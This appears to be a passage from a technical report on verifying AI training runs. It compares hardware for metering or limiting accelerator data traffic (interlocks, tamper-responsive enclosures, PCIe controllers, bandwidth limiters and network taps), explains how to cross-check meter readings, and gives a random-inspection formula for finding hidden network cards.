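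Dedicated hardware could provide better evidence, but much of it isn't ready to use.

| Hardware | What exists |
|---|---|
| Interlock on the accelerator's data path | proposal |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | product for small security modules, proposal for AI accelerators |
| Controller on the PCIe path | prototype, built to protect data |
| PCIe device authentication and encryption | product, on some recent hardware |
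| Bandwidth limiter for one tray of a rack | prototype |
| Bandwidth limiter for a 72-GPU group | proposal |
| Network taps | product for ordinary networks, prototype for AI verification |

### The interlock and its enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's interlock would address both coverage and accuracy. If it sits on the only path into and out of the accelerator, no data can go around it. It also takes its own readings, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the accelerator or understand how the accelerator works internally.

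Data would pass through a buffer that a small "guarantee processor" can read. This processor would check the traffic against agreed rules and sign the result. In the full design the interlock also encrypts the traffic, but a simpler version that only reads the buffer would be enough to count bytes.

Petrie and Aarne list four possible positions. The bandwidths below use their figures for an H100 and add both directions together.

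| Position | Traffic to handle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's own die | 1,028 GB/s over NVLink and PCIe | only the chip's designer can add it |
| On a small chip beside the die | 1,028 GB/s | space is tight, and every link has to run through it |
| In the high-bandwidth memory | about 3,000 GB/s | most of this traffic isn't exchanged with other chips |
| In a separate relay or switch | depends on which links it carries | data can leave over other links |

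Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outside developers to modify. But an interlock in the paired NICs alone would miss gradients that reach another card through host memory. The NIC can read GPU memory directly, which might reveal some of this activity. However, those reads pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify them.

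An enclosure around the whole server could close this gap if every port in its wall had an interlock. Gradients could still enter host memory, but they couldn't leave the server uncounted. Alternatively, the manufacturer could connect the GPU's PCIe link only to the NIC, so that all traffic between CPU and GPU had to pass through the interlock. Rewiring PCIe wouldn't be enough on a GB300, where the GPU reaches host memory over NVLink-C2C.

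The enclosure also has to stop the operator from adding a new path. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the breach and reacts, for example by erasing its keys or destroying the chip. Tamper evidence may be enough for a meter, because an inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to rely on the count. A bandwidth limit has to keep working, so it needs an enclosure that can disable the accelerator before anyone removes the limit.

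Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to build a responsive enclosure. A mesh of fine conductors in the wall changes resistance when somebody cuts it. Charged capacitors can then send a destructive voltage through the chip, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Another option is to derive the device's secret key from the electrical properties of the wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key and the device can no longer sign valid reports.

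As of April 2025, four products held the highest rating for physical protection under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic equipment. IBM and Private Machines sold them, and nobody had publicly broken one, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and removing that heat usually requires passing air or liquid through the enclosure wall.

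Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because a large training run needs many accelerators, and opening hundreds of enclosures without leaving a trace is much harder than opening one. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods, such as seals and cameras, to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years.

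### A controller on the PCIe path

A trusted device between the accelerator and the PCIe bus could count traffic to the host without any change to the accelerator. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar device to protect cloud customers' data. This controller inspects every PCIe packet going to or from the accelerator, blocks unauthorised packets, and encrypts or checks the others as needed.

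The prototype used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It worked with five accelerators from three companies, including NVIDIA's A100, and slowed language models by 0.05% to 5.67%. Counting alone should slow them less, since it needs no encryption.

Each PCIe packet has a header that gives the length of its data, the device that requested the transfer, and the address. A controller could therefore add up the lengths without reading the data. It could also use the addresses to separate traffic bound for host memory from traffic bound for a NIC. The operator's software normally assigns those addresses, however, so the total would be more reliable than the split.

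This prototype would need more work to become a meter. It doesn't cover NVLink, and an operator could remove or bypass it unless an enclosure prevented that. Wang and colleagues also trust the protected host software and the accelerator's manufacturer, but an inspector might trust neither. The A100's PCIe link is slower than those of current GPUs, so the measured overhead may not apply to newer servers.

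Newer hardware has some protection built into PCIe. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets and detects changes to them. A related protocol, TDISP, lets protected software check a device's identity before sharing data with it. Wang and colleagues point out that both the server and the accelerator must support these features, which excludes a lot of older equipment. NVIDIA's H100 can also encrypt its PCIe traffic, though this adds some delay.

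These features would help an inspector confirm that the declared GPU is at the end of a link and that nobody has altered its data on the way. But they don't count bytes, and an authenticated GPU can still send gradients to host memory over an encrypted link.

### Limiters and taps at the boundary

Equipment at the edge of a server or rack can cover host-staged traffic without tracing its route inside. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth for each tray, a server-sized unit in a rack. A limiter on a tray's network ports wouldn't restrict NVLink, which in an NVL72 connects GPUs in different trays.

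*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the startup Lucid Computing, proposes limiting the traffic that enters or leaves all 72 GPUs in such a rack as a group. It suggests a limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute, and estimates that even inference with many images would need only 30 to 60 MB/s. A router outside the racks would send each user request to a random rack, which would make it harder for racks to pass intermediate results to one another.

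Lucid estimates that these restrictions would make training a 60-trillion-parameter model at least 350 times more expensive. The estimate comes from an analysis by Anthropic's Claude, and Lucid hasn't yet built the system or tried to attack it. Much of the added cost comes from the model's size, since holding one copy during training, including its optimizer state, would take the memory of 36 to 71 racks. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit in one rack, so an operator could use DiLoCo to exchange updates far less often. Lucid acknowledges that its design gives weaker assurance for smaller models.

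Two governments that distrust each other could each install a limiter on the same cable, in series. Traffic can't exceed the lower of the two limits, so each government needs to trust only its own device. Two meters in series would offer a similar check, because their counts should match.

A network tap copies traffic as it passes. On optical fibre, a passive splitter can divert a little of the light without interrupting the connection. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that stock exchanges already use taps to record trading, and estimates that suitable hardware costs less than $10,000 per unit. For AI data centres, Cankaya estimates that tapping the storage network would take about 0.3–0.5% of the total cost, and tapping the optical parts of the compute network 0.2–1.5%. A byte counter would need less equipment than these designs, which also fingerprint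 or sample the contents.

Copper cables are harder to tap because a device has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct it and send it on. Current devices each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay. The alternative is to modify the switch chip, which requires its manufacturer's help. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Taps placed only between large groups of chips would also miss the traffic inside each group. Some groups of Google TPUs have more than 9,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run without any traffic reaching those taps.

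The operator may fear that an inspector's tap will leak secrets. In their design for a gateway at the data centre's edge, Cankaya and colleagues address this by putting a splitter on the cable that carries reports to the inspector. The operator can compare every bit sent with its own records, so the two sides don't need a chip that both trust. A byte meter could use the same arrangement. The design provides evidence of accuracy, but it assumes that separate physical monitoring forces all traffic through the gateway.

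Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention prototype taps by Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot with taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Physical assurance is further behind. Amodo's progress tracker rates work on confirming that taps are properly installed and on physical security as not on track, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

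### Comparing independent meters

An inspector can test the readings by measuring the same traffic in several places. The next table uses the 70-billion-parameter example, in which each server sends 278 GB to other servers per training step. For one server, it lists the bytes its GPUs send over PCIe, the bytes its listed NICs send, and the bytes sent to the switches those NICs connect to.

| What happens | GPUs, over PCIe | NIC counters | Switch counters |
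|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPUDirect RDMA | 278 GB | 278 GB | 278 GB |
| NIC counters report half the traffic | 278 GB | 139 GB | 278 GB |
| Half the traffic leaves through an unlisted card | 278 GB | 139 GB | 139 GB |
| CPUs add the gradients | 140 GB | 278 GB | 278 GB |
| Fine-tuning on one server, optimizer state in host memory | 140 GB | almost none | almost none |

The comparison between NIC and switch counts is the easiest to interpret. NICs and switches are at opposite ends of the same cables, so a large difference suggests a false reading or a fault. The comparison can't reveal an unlisted card, because traffic through that card is missing from both counts.

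Comparing the GPUs' traffic counts with the NICs' can reveal an unlisted card, but legitimate work can produce the same pattern. In the fine-tuning example, 140 GB leaves the GPUs and never reaches a NIC. An operator running a large job entirely through unlisted cards could claim to be fine-tuning in this way, and the inspector would have to open the server to check.

Even untampered meters won't match exactly, because PCIe and network packets carry headers as well as data. Avesani and colleagues note that this extra traffic is harder to determine on NVLink because NVLink is proprietary. The inspector therefore needs to measure the normal difference between two meters before treating a gap as suspicious.

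An inspector can also check the counts against computation and power. In the training example, a server performs about 50,000 operations for every byte it sends to other servers. If the GPUs do that much work but the NICs send almost nothing, the work may be confined to one server, or the counts may be missing some traffic. The operator might also be exchanging updates only every 30 steps, which would raise the ratio to about 1.5 million operations per byte. A mismatch gives the inspector a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause.

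These checks are useful only if the operator can't falsify all the readings in the same way. A GPU's own reports of PCIe traffic, computation and power may all pass through one piece of software the operator controls. A power meter on the supply cable and a counter on an inspector's switch are more independent. Petrie and Aarne note that power use is hard to falsify without physical changes.

Inspectors also need an agreed response to mismatches. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on AI verification, warns that a mismatch doesn't by itself show whether cheating, a hardware fault or a software error caused it. Dismissing every mismatch as a fault makes cheating safer, but the agreement could collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating. The post recommends testing the system beforehand to find its usual false alarms and their causes.

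### Testing coverage with known workloads

The inspector could test coverage by sending a known amount of data over every route and checking which counters rise:

1. List every way out of the server and match each one to a meter or a seal. The list should include the GPU-paired NICs, storage cards, management ports, empty expansion slots, removable drives and any wireless equipment.
2. Leave the server idle and record the background traffic.
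3. Send 1 TB between two GPUs over NVLink, then between servers by GPUDirect RDMA. Repeat the transfer through host memory, using each network card in turn and both RDMA and TCP where the card supports them.
4. Run a known training job with the GPUs adding the gradients, then with the CPUs adding them, to find out how the counts change.
5. Disconnect every metered network link while a job is running across several servers. If the servers continue to exchange data, there is a route missing from the list.

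Sending 1 TB through host memory and a storage card should add about 1 TB to both the sending GPU's PCIe count and the storage card's count. The NVLink and paired-NIC counts should stay almost unchanged. If the storage card's count doesn't rise, its meter is faulty or the data took another route.

Inspectors would need to repeat these tests at unpredictable times and after repairs, because an operator could pass the first test and then change the wiring. An operator could also leave a hidden card unused whenever inspectors were present, so the tests can't replace physical inspection. Lucid's design calls for inspectors to look inside the GPU servers for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

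Opening every server may be impractical, but a random sample can be enough. Cankaya and colleagues give a formula for checking records that also applies here. If a fraction *p* of the servers has a hidden connection, the chance of finding at least one by inspecting *k* servers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a data centre has 12,500 eight-GPU servers and the operator adds hidden cards to 128 of them, enough for the 70-billion-parameter example. That is about 1% of the servers, so inspecting 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one modified server. This assumes that inspectors recognise a hidden card when they open the server, and that the operator cannot remove it after learning which servers will be inspected.
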